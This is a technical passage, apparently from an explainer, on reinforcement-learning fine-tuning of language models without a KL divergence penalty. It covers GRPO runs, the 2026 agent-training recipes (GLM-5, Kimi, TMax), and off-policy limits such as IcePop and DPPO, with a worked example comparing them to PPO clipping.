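Without a KL term, the developer has to control how far the policy moves through clipping, the learning rate and the number of rounds. In the idealised rounds, stopping earlier has the same effect as a larger β. Pass-or-fail rewards also limit movement, because once every response to a prompt is correct, all the advantages are zero and that prompt stops changing the policy. A learned reward model usually has no maximum score at which this would happen.

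Lambert shows the logs of a GRPO run with no divergence penalty (β = 0) that started from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model. Over about a million responses, the reward kept rising, while the divergence rose and then fluctuated. He considers this a healthy run. The run shows that training without the penalty doesn't always lead to runaway drift, at least when a program checks the answers.

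### Recipes from 2026

Several open-weight developers have dropped the penalty for models that use tools over many turns. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither the penalty nor a reference model.

The TMax project, in which Lambert took part, trained agents to work in a computer terminal, both with and without a KL penalty. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe used β = 0. This comparison is more useful than a bare statement of settings, but it covers only one kind of task. Some loss of reward is also expected, because the RLHF objective gives up reward to keep the policy close to the reference model. Whether the smaller divergence was worth the lost reward depends on how much a developer cares about the model's other abilities.

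The TMax team found that training instabilities grew when the model took more than ten turns in a conversation and were absent below five. Long tasks like these worsen the problems caused by old samples and by mismatches between the generation and training software. The more urgent danger is then that the policy drifts away from the distribution that produced its samples, which a penalty for leaving the reference model addresses only indirectly.

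Newer recipes therefore limit the difference between the policy being trained and the one that generated the samples. GLM-5 uses IcePop and Kimi K3 uses a similar rule, and both drop the gradient from tokens outside the limit. Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) also drops tokens, but replaces PPO's ratio with an estimate of how much probability has moved.

Suppose one token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 and another's from 0.80 to 0.95. The first has a ratio of 2, so PPO with a clipping range of 0.2 stops rewarding further increases, although the probability has risen by only 0.1 percentage points. The second has a ratio of 1.19 and stays within the range, although its probability has risen by 15 points. A limit of 10 points on the change in probability would allow further increases for the first token and exclude the second.
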